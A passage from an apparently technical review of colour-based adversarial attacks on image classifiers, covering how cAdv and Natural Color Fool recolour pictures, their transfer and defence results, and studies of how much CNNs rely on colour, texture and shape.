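Applying CIEDE2000 to each pixel separately ignores how the eye blends fine detail. The first section compared a uniform shift of 6 in b with a coin toss that moves each pixel up or down by 6. CIEDE2000 gives the two changes broadly similar totals, but from far enough away the random changes blend together and the wall looks its original colour, while the uniform shift stays visible. Bouman (2025), in *Digital Image Processing*, warns against applying Lab directly to images for this reason, and adds that the eye responds differently to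 fine detail in lightness and in colour. *A top down description of S-CIELAB and CIEDE2000* explains one remedy, which is to blur the picture roughly as the eye does before applying the formula. Without that step, CIEDE2000 may overstate how visible fine colour noise is, so the attacks' changes could be harder to see than their scores suggest.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Perceptual Color Differences of Smartphone Photographs*, tested CIEDE2000 on 30,000 pairs of photographs. Twenty people rated the colour difference in each pair. The CIEDE2000 difference, averaged over the picture, had a correlation of 0.73 with their ratings over all pairs, and 0.83 when both pictures came from the same shot. A small neural network trained on such ratings reached 0.85 over all pairs. LPIPS, which Laidlaw and Feizi had used as evidence for ReColorAdv, reached 0.43.

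The formula therefore works fairly well on photographs when colours change over broad areas. The colours in these pairs changed that way because of photo filters, editing software, display settings and different phones. Such changes resemble ColorFool's more than PerC-AL's. The ratings don't directly test the formula on noise that varies from pixel to pixel, and thresholds for natural scenes have to come from separate experiments.

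## cAdv and Natural Color Fool: recolouring with colours learned from photographs

The attacks based on CIEDE2000 keep every colour close to the original. cAdv and Natural Color Fool allow much larger changes and use photographs to determine which new colours are plausible, whereas ColorFool uses limits set by hand for a few kinds of region. cAdv uses a neural network that has learned to colour black-and-white photographs, and Natural Color Fool uses a library of colours taken from photographs of 150 kinds of object and surface.

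### A network that colours grey photographs

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, introduced cAdv. Its colouring network comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*, who built it to help people colour old photographs. The network works in Lab and takes three inputs:

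- the lightness L of every pixel;
- hints, which are a and b values at a few points chosen by the user;
- a mask marking the points that have a hint, without which the network could not distinguish a grey hint (a and b both zero) from no hint.

The network outputs a and b values for every pixel and leaves the lightness unchanged. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They removed the colours, revealed them again at a few random points (usually fewer than ten), and trained the network to restore the rest. For 1% of the training pictures they revealed all the colours, so that the network would learn to copy its hints.

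A second output estimates how likely each of 313 colours is at each pixel. For vegetation, the likely colours are mostly shades of green, while for a parrot's feathers they vary widely.

The network also follows unlikely hints. When Zhang and colleagues put three green points on an actor's face, it coloured the whole face green. It uses what it has learned about plausible colours to fill in what the hints don't determine, but not to override them.

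### How cAdv changes the hints

cAdv starts with hints copied from the original photograph, then uses gradient descent to adjust the hints and the mask. This requires white-box access to the classifier. The attack is targeted, so the attacker chooses a wrong label t in advance and looks for the hints h and mask m that minimise

J(F(C(L, h, m)), t)

C is the colouring network, F is the classifier, and J is the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the classifier gives the target label probability p. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.7. The formula has no term for naturalness, so how realistic the result looks depends on the colouring network and the hints the search starts with.

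To choose those hints, Bhattad and colleagues divide the picture into eight clusters and measure how uncertain the colouring network's predictions are for each one. They use entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th colour. A pixel with a 90% chance of one colour and a 10% chance of another has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, compared with 3 bits for a pixel that is equally likely to be any of eight colours.

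The attack takes its hints from the clusters with the lowest entropy, so a lawn would tend to keep its original green, while a painted door, which could be almost any colour, would be free to change.

Taking hints from more clusters keeps more of the picture close to its original colours but gives the attack less freedom. Too few hints can make the colours look unnatural, while too many make the search difficult, so Bhattad and colleagues used 50.

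### Colours that classifiers associate with a label

When Bhattad and colleagues let the attack recolour pictures without these constraints, the new colours often matched the target label. Pictures altered towards "golf cart" turned green, and pictures altered towards "tench", a freshwater fish, turned blue. Golf carts are often photographed on grass, and the classifier had apparently learned to associate the label with the green of the grass as well as with the cart. These few examples don't measure how often colour decides a label.

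A companion attack, tAdv, changes texture. It adds some of the texture of a second photograph, usually one of the target class, to the picture under attack. It measures texture with a method from style transfer, the technique that repaints a photograph in the style of a given painting. For each pair of features in a neural network, the method measures how strongly the two occur together, averaged over the whole picture. These averages don't record where the features are, just as a histogram doesn't record where colours are. tAdv then adjusts the pixels to bring these measurements closer to those of the second photograph and to make the target label more likely. For example, a smooth object might gain a faint pattern of fur or scales while its colours stay much the same.

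### The cAdv user study

Bhattad and colleagues describe their images as photorealistic, and they tested this claim on people. Online workers saw an altered picture and its original for three seconds and had to pick the realistic one. They chose the altered picture 47.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were equally convincing.

If workers guessed whenever they didn't recognise the altered picture, they recognised it in about 5% of trials (1 − 2 × 0.476). The true share could be higher, because some workers may have noticed a difference and preferred the altered colours.

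The 47.6% is for the variant that takes hints from all eight clusters, which stays closest to the original colours, so it doesn't show how natural the freer variants look. The paper also gives scores for the two norm-bounded attacks it tested for comparison, but the two attacks' scores are swapped between two of its tables.

The colouring network was much less convincing in an earlier test. Zhang and colleagues showed workers a real photograph and an artificially coloured one in succession, for one second each, and asked which was artificial. Again, 50% would mean that workers could not tell the two apart. Pictures the network coloured without hints fooled them 18.6% of the time. The rate rose to 30.0% when novices had spent a minute adding hints, with suggestions from the network.

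These pictures did not even have to fool a classifier. The questions and viewing times differed, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The novices had never seen the original colours, whereas cAdv starts from them. cAdv's realism therefore probably comes more from the hints it copies than from what the network learned about plausible colours.

Measurements of colour error are consistent with this. Without hints, the network's colours typically differed from the originals by about 15 levels out of 255, compared with about 18 for leaving the pictures grey. When the network received all the original colours as hints, the error fell to about 3. Zhang and colleagues caution that such measures penalise plausible colours that differ from the originals.

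### Natural Color Fool's colour library

In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) thought that earlier colour attacks transferred poorly because they had given up too much freedom in order to look natural. Their attack takes its colours from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects and surfaces. For each of 150 classes, such as car or mountain, they sort the examples into 20 groups by colour. They store the colour distribution of one example from each group, giving a library of 3,000. They don't average the examples in a group because the average might not look natural.

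The attack needs a substitute classifier to which the attacker has white-box access:

1. A segmentation network finds the classes in the picture and the share of its area that each one covers.
2. For each class, the attack draws one of the 20 stored distributions at random.
3. It mixes the drawn distributions, weighted by area, into one target distribution for the whole picture.
4. It converts the picture to Lab and gives every pixel x the new colour T(x − μ) + μ′, where μ is the picture's mean colour and μ′ is the target's. The 3 × 3 matrix T makes the spread of the three channels, and the way they vary together, match the target.
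5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has 50 candidates and keeps the one that gives a wrong label the largest lead over the correct one.
6. It improves T with 15 gradient steps, which may change each entry by up to 0.2.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 ten times and keeps the best result.

Step 3 weakens the link between a class and its colours, although Yuan and colleagues say that the mapping approximately gives each class the colours drawn for it. The formula uses only the mean and spread of the whole picture, and it applies the same T everywhere.

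Suppose that half of a picture shows a face with an a value of 15 and the other half a slightly greenish wall with an a value of −5. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 10. The library supplies an a value of 10 for the person and 50 for the wall, a strong red that is quite possible for a wall. The target then has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20. For a single channel, T is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 2:

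- The face becomes 2 × (15 − 5) + 30 = 50.
- The wall becomes 2 × (−5 − 5) + 30 = 10.

The face ends up with the red meant for the wall because the original face was redder than the wall and the mapping preserves that order. Real pictures have three channels and many colours, but the formula still does not ensure that a colour reaches the class it came from. Unlike ColorFool, the attack also has no special protection for people.

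Using one mapping has the advantage that segmentation mistakes cannot leave visible boundaries, as they could with ColorFool. The choice of segmentation network also matters little. Success against VGG-19 varied only from 68.0% to 72.1% across the three networks that Yuan and colleagues tried.

### Transfer to convolutional networks and transformers

Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and did not test scene classifiers. They attacked convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how to combine information from them. The table shows the share of pictures each network mislabelled after an attack on ResNet-18. ViT-S and DeiT-S are transformers.

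| Attack | ResNet-18 (attacked directly) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 19.2% | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| Hue shift | 93.4% | 46.9% | 37.0% | 31.3% | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 39.9% | 38.1% | 38.2% | 21.4% | 17.3% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | 40.8% | 41.2% | 41.6% | 34.4% | 30.4% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 27.8% | 22.9% | 28.1% | 35.5% | 9.2% |
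| Adversarial Color Enhancement | 99.4% | 26.0% | 18.3% | 27.6% | 21.6% | 9.1% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | 72.1% | 66.7% | 48.3% | 53.0% | 32.8% |

These success rates include pictures that the network mislabelled before the attack, shown in the first row, but those errors are too few to explain Natural Color Fool's lead. Even if all of VGG-19's earlier errors remained, the attack made it mislabel at least (72.1 − 11.4)/88.6, or about 69%, of the pictures it had labelled correctly. For Adversarial Color Enhancement on DeiT-S, the same calculation gives less than 4%.

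Natural Color Fool had an average success rate of 54.5% across four convolutional substitutes and all the networks that had not been attacked directly. The 2018 hue shift came second with 39.5%, just ahead of cAdv with about 38%.

cAdv did better on DeiT-S. Its pictures fooled that transformer slightly more often than Natural Color Fool's when VGG-19 was the substitute, and also when another transformer was. Natural Color Fool was much stronger from transformers to convolutional networks, with an average of 59.8% compared with 36.8% for cAdv. The substitute also matters for cAdv, since pictures made against Inception-V3 fooled ResNet-50 only 20.8% of the time.

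### How much do random colours achieve?

Yuan and colleagues also ran the control experiment that was missing for ColorFool. They recoloured pictures with random draws from the library, without using a classifier, and compared them with pictures the attack had optimised against Inception-V3.

| Version | Inception-V3 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 19.2% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 13.3% |
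| One random set of colours | 27.3% | 30.9% | 24.2% | 32.7% |
| Best of 50 random sets | 51.6% | 42.2% | 33.0% | 38.3% |
| Full attack | 83.8% | 57.7% | 47.7% | 45.3% |

They conclude that random colours are ineffective. This fits the result on Inception-V3, but on the other networks random colours account for a large part of the effect. They raise VGG-19's error rate by 19.5 percentage points, about two-fifths of the full attack's increase, and ViT-S's by 19.4 points, about three-fifths. Random colours from the library even fooled VGG-19 more often than pictures that cAdv had optimised against Inception-V3, which fooled it 23.4% of the time.

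Part of the apparent transfer therefore comes from a general weakness to unusual colours. The search still adds a good deal, though this may be partly because its colour changes are stronger than random ones.

The library seems to matter mainly because it allows large changes. When Yuan and colleagues removed it and let the gradient steps adjust the original colours slightly, only 18.6% of the pictures fooled VGG-19. Success rose quickly as they added classes to the library but levelled off after about 30 of the 150, though having the right colours for the remaining classes may still affect how natural the pictures look.

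### Defences

cAdv leaves lightness almost unchanged, so converting its pictures to grey should remove most of the attack. Yuan and colleagues tested this on VGG-19 with pictures made against Inception-V3. After conversion, the network mislabelled 27.8% of cAdv's pictures and 26.7% of unaltered ones, so almost nothing was left of the attack. But the conversion had more than doubled the errors on unaltered pictures, from 11.4%. Natural Color Fool retained more of its effect, with 37.9%, probably because its matrix also changes lightness.

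Other filters raised VGG-19's error rate on Natural Color Fool's pictures, but they raised it slightly more on unaltered ones. VGG-19 mislabelled 57.7% of the attacked pictures without a filter, 62.6% after JPEG compression and 73.5% after ComDefend, a neural network that compresses pictures to remove adversarial noise. On unaltered pictures, the error rate rose from 11.4% to 17.4% with JPEG and to 28.2% with ComDefend. Yuan and colleagues say that the defences boosted the attack, but the damage the filters do to any picture can explain the extra errors. The filters evidently still fail to remove the recolouring.

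Bhattad and colleagues report that cAdv remains effective against JPEG compression and adversarially trained models. But when Fazlija and colleagues later tested both attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, cAdv succeeded on only 30.8% of pictures, while Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92.2%. Adversarial training against small pixel changes may therefore protect somewhat against cAdv, but it gives little protection against Natural Color Fool.

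### Image-quality scores

Yuan and colleagues call their changes "human-imperceptible" but also acknowledge that the colours change significantly. They claim that the pictures look natural. They did not test this on viewers, relying instead on example pictures and two versions of NIMA, the automatic quality score used for ColorFool.

| Pictures | Technical score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.03 | 4.46 |
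| Adversarial Color Enhancement | 5.01 | 4.33 |
| Natural Color Fool | 4.94 | 4.36 |
| Hue shift | 4.92 | 4.33 |
| ColorFool | 4.92 | 4.44 |
| ReColorAdv | 4.89 | 4.12 |
| cAdv | 4.72 | 4.22 |

Natural Color Fool's scores are only about 0.1 below those of unaltered pictures, but the hue shift scores almost the same, even though its colours are often lurid. The scores also don't match the user study by Zhao and colleagues, although the attack settings differed. cAdv did best with the workers in that study but has the lowest technical score, while ColorFool did worst with them but has the highest aesthetic score of any attack.

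### Plausible colours in the wrong place

Both attacks assume that a colour common for a kind of surface will look natural on a particular example of it. This can fail because the classes are broad. ADE20K has only one class for animals among its 150, so Natural Color Fool may recolour a lizard with a horse's colours. Fazlija and colleagues show an example in which the attack turns a green lizard an unrealistic red. The picture's correct ImageNet label is "green lizard", which people might no longer choose for a red animal, so the attack may not even preserve the label.

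Lighting is another difficulty, because the library stores whichever colour the camera recorded, and a wall under a lamp looks more orange than the same wall in daylight. Natural Color Fool draws colours for each class independently, so it can combine a lamplit wall with a midday sky. It then applies one mapping to the whole picture, so the result may resemble a tinted filter or a change in lighting. That can look natural in a picture of painted walls, but skin and grass take on the tint too.

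The main concern with cAdv is that neighbouring colours may not match. A parked car could be red or blue, so the colouring network's prediction for each pixel is uncertain, but both halves of a door should still match. Zhang and colleagues note that in natural images colour almost never changes without a change in lightness. When they gave the network a plain square with one red hint and one blue hint, it drew an irregular seam between the two colours. An attack that adjusts hints to fool a classifier can create the same kind of conflict. A hint can also affect areas outside its object. In one example, the colour a user chose for a pair of jeans spread to the background.

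This is consistent with the distinctive patches of colour that Fazlija and colleagues saw in cAdv's images. On average, their participants rated images from both cAdv and Natural Color Fool closer to "definitely modified" than to "probably modified", but the attacks may have needed stronger colours than in the original papers because the classifier was adversarially trained.

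## How much networks rely on colour, texture and shape

cAdv turned pictures green when its target label was "golf cart", so the classifier had evidently linked that label to a colour. Finding out how much networks rely on colour in general takes controlled experiments, and many of these come from a dispute about texture and shape. They measure two different things. Cue preference is which kind of information decides a model's answer when two kinds conflict, as in a picture of a cat with elephant skin. Feature reliance is how much accuracy a model loses when someone removes one kind of information from ordinary pictures. A network could follow the elephant skin in the first test and still recognise most cats without any texture.

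### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known measurement of which cues networks prefer, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, clock and bottle, and 48 texture pictures, three per category. The animal textures were usually close-ups of skin or fur, and those for manufactured objects often showed many of the objects together, such as bottles side by side. They then used style transfer, which tAdv also draws on, to repaint the objects with the textures. This produced 1,280 pictures, and the analysis excluded those whose shape and texture came from the same category.

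Ten people saw each picture for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by a burst of visual noise. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told participants there was no right answer. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures.

| Who classified the pictures | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
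|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages exclude answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Such answers were common because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, but these people still tended to choose the shape. The researchers also made simpler conflicting pictures by filling one object's silhouette with another object's texture. The networks preferred texture less strongly in these pictures, so the size of the preference depends partly on how the pictures combine shape and texture.

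Whether a network relies on texture or shape also depends on its training. The researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. The earlier experiments with negatives had a similar result.

A network can do well on ordinary ImageNet pictures without learning overall shapes. BagNet-9, which uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ignores how they are arranged, had the correct label among its top five answers 70.0% of the time. A BagNet-9 trained and tested on the repainted pictures reached only 10.0%. The patches contain colour as well as texture, so both may contribute to BagNet-9's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

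Geirhos and colleagues found that networks and people recognised the 160 objects as well in grey as in colour. But they had kept only photographs that all four networks classified correctly in colour. These photographs probably contain plenty of evidence besides colour, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer copies colours and fragments of outlines from one picture to another, as well as texture. A network that labels a cat repainted with elephant skin "elephant" may be responding to the skin's grey colour as well as its wrinkles, so a test using such images cannot separate colour from texture.

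Burgert and colleagues also argue that the cue-conflict test is unbalanced. The texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape covers only part of it. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all over a picture, which gives the texture an advantage. People chose between icons that were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. This might help explain why even people told to name the texture tended to choose the shape. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead of icons in their own study but did not repeat the cue-conflict test that way, so the size of this effect is unknown.

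Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people can recognise both the shapes and the textures. They had 88 people each classify 100 pictures by shape or by texture, and measured how much people agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. On the cue-conflict pictures, kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People may therefore prefer shape so strongly partly because they could not identify some of the textures. Some shapes are also unrecognisable, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin.

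The scoring is also a problem, because a network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same preference score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%, even though the second network uses both cues far more. The score also changes with the list of permitted answers. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks answer with any ImageNet label, the networks identified the shape in 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%, on average. When the answers were restricted to preselected categories, the averages rose to 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape preference of 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one.

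Kim and colleagues therefore built a new set of pictures that tests each cue separately, using shapes from objects such as hourglasses and textures from objects such as strawberries. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Convolutional networks labelled 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures correctly. Because the shapes and textures come from different objects, this gap is weak evidence that the networks rely more on texture.

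### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured feature reliance directly. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories, and changed them in four ways:

- They converted the pictures to grey.
- They smoothed away fine detail with a bilateral filter, which largely preserves edges, to suppress texture.
- They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares, to disrupt the overall shape.
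- They did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts such as a wheel or a face.

Twenty people each saw only one version of any picture, for 200 milliseconds. The table shows what share of their original accuracy the people and some of the networks kept. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and MobileNetV3 is a small one. ViT and CLIP are transformers, and CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures paired with text.

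| Who classified the pictures | Colour removed | Texture suppressed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 92.4% | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.8% | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96.9% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 85.9% | 76.1% | 79.5% | 21.7% |
| ViT | 97.7% | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
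| CLIP | 98.4% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

An appendix lists some of the same numbers as plain accuracies. This is probably a mistake, because it would mean that people did better on grey pictures (99.9%) than on the originals (96.9%).

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same architecture, yet the one with modern training kept more than twice as much of its accuracy under the finer shuffle. Colour mattered least for every network in the table.

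All the losses probably look small because the researchers mostly picked photographs that a ResNet50 had classified with the most confidence, and such pictures can lose some evidence and keep the same label. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a standard ResNet50 kept only 62% of its accuracy on average without texture, and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Texture mattered more than colour in 77.6% of the classes. The classes with unusually high colour reliance included coffeepots, ladles and sunglasses, which have no obvious typical colour.

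Shuffling also leaves visible seams between the squares. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled picture onto the intact original. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet50 scored 54.0% on intact pictures with seams added and 6.9% on shuffled ones. The seams could therefore account for about half of the drop in score at that grid size, although they also cut through some of the object's edges. With a 4-by-4 grid, the scores were 80.9% and 54.8%. The network's reliance on local shape is probably lower than the 27.6% in the table suggests.

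In a further experiment that combined the changes, a network pretrained on ImageNet did best when only shape remained and worse when only texture remained. It lost almost all its accuracy when both were suppressed, leaving little but colour. Colour alone is therefore a poor guide to objects, even if it helps a network choose between labels that fit the shape and texture.

### Matching the damage

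*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the accuracy losses caused by different image operations are comparable only when the operations do similar amounts of damage. If a network loses 70% of its accuracy when images are shuffled and 20% when they are smoothed, it may rely more on shape than on texture, or the shuffling may have destroyed more of the picture.

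They measure damage without using the networks under test. A fixed formula describes every picture by the strength of its coarse and fine patterns in different places and colour channels. The researchers then find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered pictures. In that space they calculate

J = spread between the category averages / spread within the categories

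A high J means that the categories form tight, well-separated clusters. The damage done by an operation, which they call the Semantic Degradation Index, is

SDI = 1 − J after the operation / J before it

If smoothing lowers J from 4 to 3, for example, the SDI is 0.25. The researchers applied a Gaussian blur to suppress texture and a grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly, to disrupt shape. They tried both at many strengths and compared the networks' accuracy at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under the blur than under the distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

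Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffle with the gentler distortion and the bilateral filter with an ordinary blur, so it is unclear how much of this reversal comes from the matching. The next table shows how much accuracy the networks kept at one fixed setting of each operation, before any matching.

| Network | Blur | Distortion | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 64.1% | 72.3% | 87.6% |
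| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% | 94.1% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% | 90.4% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% | 95.4% |
| Average of five transformers | 83.6% | 84.2% | 96.1% |

Four of the five convolutional networks already lost more accuracy to the blur, so much of the reversal may come from the new operations.

A Gaussian blur also softens edges. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, it preserved 66% of an image's shape score, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. Some of the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore come from local shape. Their damage scale also has a weakness, because they fitted the space to the same 800 pictures on which they calculated the original J. This probably exaggerates how well the categories separate before any damage, and may affect the two operations differently. Jiang and colleagues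 limit their conclusion to the operations, models, pictures and measurements they used.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with an object's overall shape, and Burgert and colleagues found that disrupting the overall shape did much less harm than breaking up small parts. Both results are consistent with networks depending on small details. Whether a patch of fur or the spokes of a wheel count as texture or local shape depends partly on how those terms are defined.

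Both suppression studies found that removing colour did the least harm in nearly every network they tested. But Jiang and colleagues treated greyscale conversion as a single fixed condition and left it out of the matched comparison, so the claim that colour matters less than texture or shape has not been tested to the standard they set for the other two.

### Greyscale tests with finer labels

An older experiment found a much larger loss. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, tested VGG-M, a small convolutional network from 2014, on colour and grey versions of some ImageNet pictures. Its error rate rose from 27.5% in colour to 51.1% in grey, so it kept only about two-thirds of its accuracy. They describe the test as preliminary, and the network is outdated, but the later tests of Natural Color Fool had a similar result, with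 conversion to grey more than doubling VGG-19's errors on pictures that had not been attacked.

The number of labels probably explains much of the difference. VGG-M chose among 1,000 labels, many of which name similar animals. Mistaking a goldfinch shown in grey for another small bird is an error with those labels, but not with 16 broad categories, where both birds count as "bird".

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, tested CNNs on grey pictures and on pictures in false colours. They made the false colours by moving each pixel's green intensity to the red channel, its blue to green and its red to blue. This is the same as shifting the hue by 240° without changing the saturation, so Hosseini and Poovendran's attack could produce the same recolouring.

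The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on five sets of pictures. The researchers trained the network only on pictures in their original colours, either from scratch or after pretraining on ImageNet.

| Pictures | Training | Original | Grey | False colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object (STL-10) | From scratch | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |
| | Pretrained | 88.1% | 80.6% | 73.5% |
| 37 breeds of cat and dog | From scratch | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
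| | Pretrained | 88.5% | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | From scratch | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| | Pretrained | 61.4% | 34.1% | 31.5% |
| 102 kinds of flower | From scratch | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| | Pretrained | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| 200 species of bird | From scratch | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| | Pretrained | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% |

The losses are far larger than in the tests with 16 categories. Singh and colleagues suggest that losses may grow with the number of labels, but the kind of label seems to matter too. The flower set and CIFAR-100 have about the same number of labels, yet without colour the network trained from scratch kept 18% of its accuracy on flowers and 51% on CIFAR-100. Different kinds of flower often have similar shapes but different colours, as do different kinds of bird, which would make colour more useful for telling them apart.

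Pretraining reduced the losses, presumably because the network had already learned features from ImageNet that depended less on colour. Burgert and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on five sets of photographs, including one of 102 kinds of flower, and describe the loss from greyscale conversion as minor. Their larger network or different training procedure could explain why they found less reliance on colour.

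False colours harmed predictions more than removing colour did in every row of the table. Singh and colleagues argue that wrong colour information damages predictions, but part of the extra loss could come from brightness, which the swap changes and greyscale conversion preserves. They also mention a possible explanation, that the swap changes the channels' histograms more than greyscale conversion does.

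### Aerial photographs and other scenes

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet50 on five collections of aerial photographs, with labels such as farmland and beach. Converting the images to greyscale hurt these networks' performance noticeably more than it did for networks trained on ordinary photographs, and suppressing texture hurt it badly. The researchers think colour is useful because it correlates strongly with land cover type. Texture is useful because fields and housing estates look like repeated patterns from above.

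Differences in training explain some of the gap. The networks for ordinary photographs had mostly been pretrained on ImageNet, while the aerial ones had been trained from scratch. When the researchers pretrained the aerial networks too, the losses from missing texture or colour shrank by up to 20%. Networks for ordinary photographs also became more sensitive to missing colour when trained from scratch.

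The task a network is trained on may even change how it represents colour. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet's object labels and replaced its last layer with one that learned to sort coloured words by hue. When they varied the hues used to train the new layer, the borders between the network's colour categories stayed in roughly the same places, and they largely agreed with those of human observers. But when they trained the same design on the same pictures to distinguish natural from man-made scenes, it did not divide the hues into such human-like categories. The experiment did not measure how much either network relied on colour to classify pictures, and choosing between two kinds of scene is much simpler than choosing among 365 places. Still, it shows that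 findings about colour in object classifiers may not carry over to scene classifiers.

None of these experiments tested a network trained on Places, so how much such networks rely on colour has to be inferred. Colour would help a scene classifier because many places have typical colours, and its long list of labels includes many similar places. It could therefore lose more accuracy on grey pictures than the few per cent lost with 16 kinds of object. The aerial results are only a rough guide, because aerial photographs lack most of the furniture, doorways and horizons that help identify a place from the ground.

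### Why recolouring can succeed when greyscale does little harm

A standard ResNet50 keeps about nine-tenths of its accuracy on greyscale pictures of common objects, yet colour attacks fool similar networks on most pictures. This is probably because converting a picture to greyscale only removes colour evidence, so the network can still use shape and texture, while recolouring adds false or unfamiliar evidence, and the attacker can search for the colours that mislead the network most.

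A hypothetical classifier shows that the two results are compatible. It adds a score for shape and texture to a score for colour, and labels a picture "beach" if the total is positive. In every picture of a beach, the shape and texture score is +3, while the colour score can be anything from −5 to +5. In a grey picture the colour score is 0, so the total is +3 and the classifier is always right. A greyscale test would therefore show no reliance on colour. But any colours that score below −3 change the label, so an attacker who can choose the colours freely will always succeed.

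Trying random recolourings would be enough to fool the classifier. If every contribution between −5 and +5 is equally likely, one recolouring in five succeeds, so the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

Singh and colleagues found that swapped colours did more harm than grey, which supports the idea that wrong colours give a network false evidence. The difference was often modest, however. In the tests of Natural Color Fool, VGG-19 also made only slightly more errors with one random set of colours (30.9%) than on grey pictures (26.7%). Searching for colours that fool the network seems to matter more. In the same tests, the full attack raised Inception-V3's error rate far more than one random set of colours did, and Hosseini and Poovendran's attack also owed most of its successes to repeated attempts.

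Another reason greyscale tests can underestimate some attacks is that greyscale conversion keeps the pattern of light and dark, while the hue shift, ReColorAdv and Natural Color Fool all change it.

The explanation as a whole is still an inference. Testing it would require giving the same network three versions of each picture, all with the same pattern of brightness: one in grey, one recoloured at random, and one recoloured by a search for colours that make that network misclassify it. None of these studies made that comparison, for objects or for scenes.

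## When people notice colour changes and when they do not

Most designers of colour attacks want to fool a network without alerting people, and several features of human vision could help them. People partly discount the colour of the lighting, see fine detail less sharply in colour than in lightness, are often unaware of colours away from where they are looking, and miss many differences between two views of a scene. Psychologists have measured these effects, but not with adversarial images, so we can only infer how well they would hide an attack. The effects also make colour changes "hard to perceive" in different senses.

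### How large a difference people can see

Foster and Reeves (2022), in *Colour constancy failures expected in colourful environments*, use a threshold of 2.2 units of ordinary Lab distance for photographs of natural scenes. This threshold comes from an earlier experiment in which people compared two side-by-side images of the same outdoor scene, one with added colour errors, and judged whether the images were the same. Another experiment by some of the same researchers gave smaller values. Researchers usually quote a threshold of about 1 for Lab, so people may be less sensitive to colour differences in a complex scene than in isolated samples.

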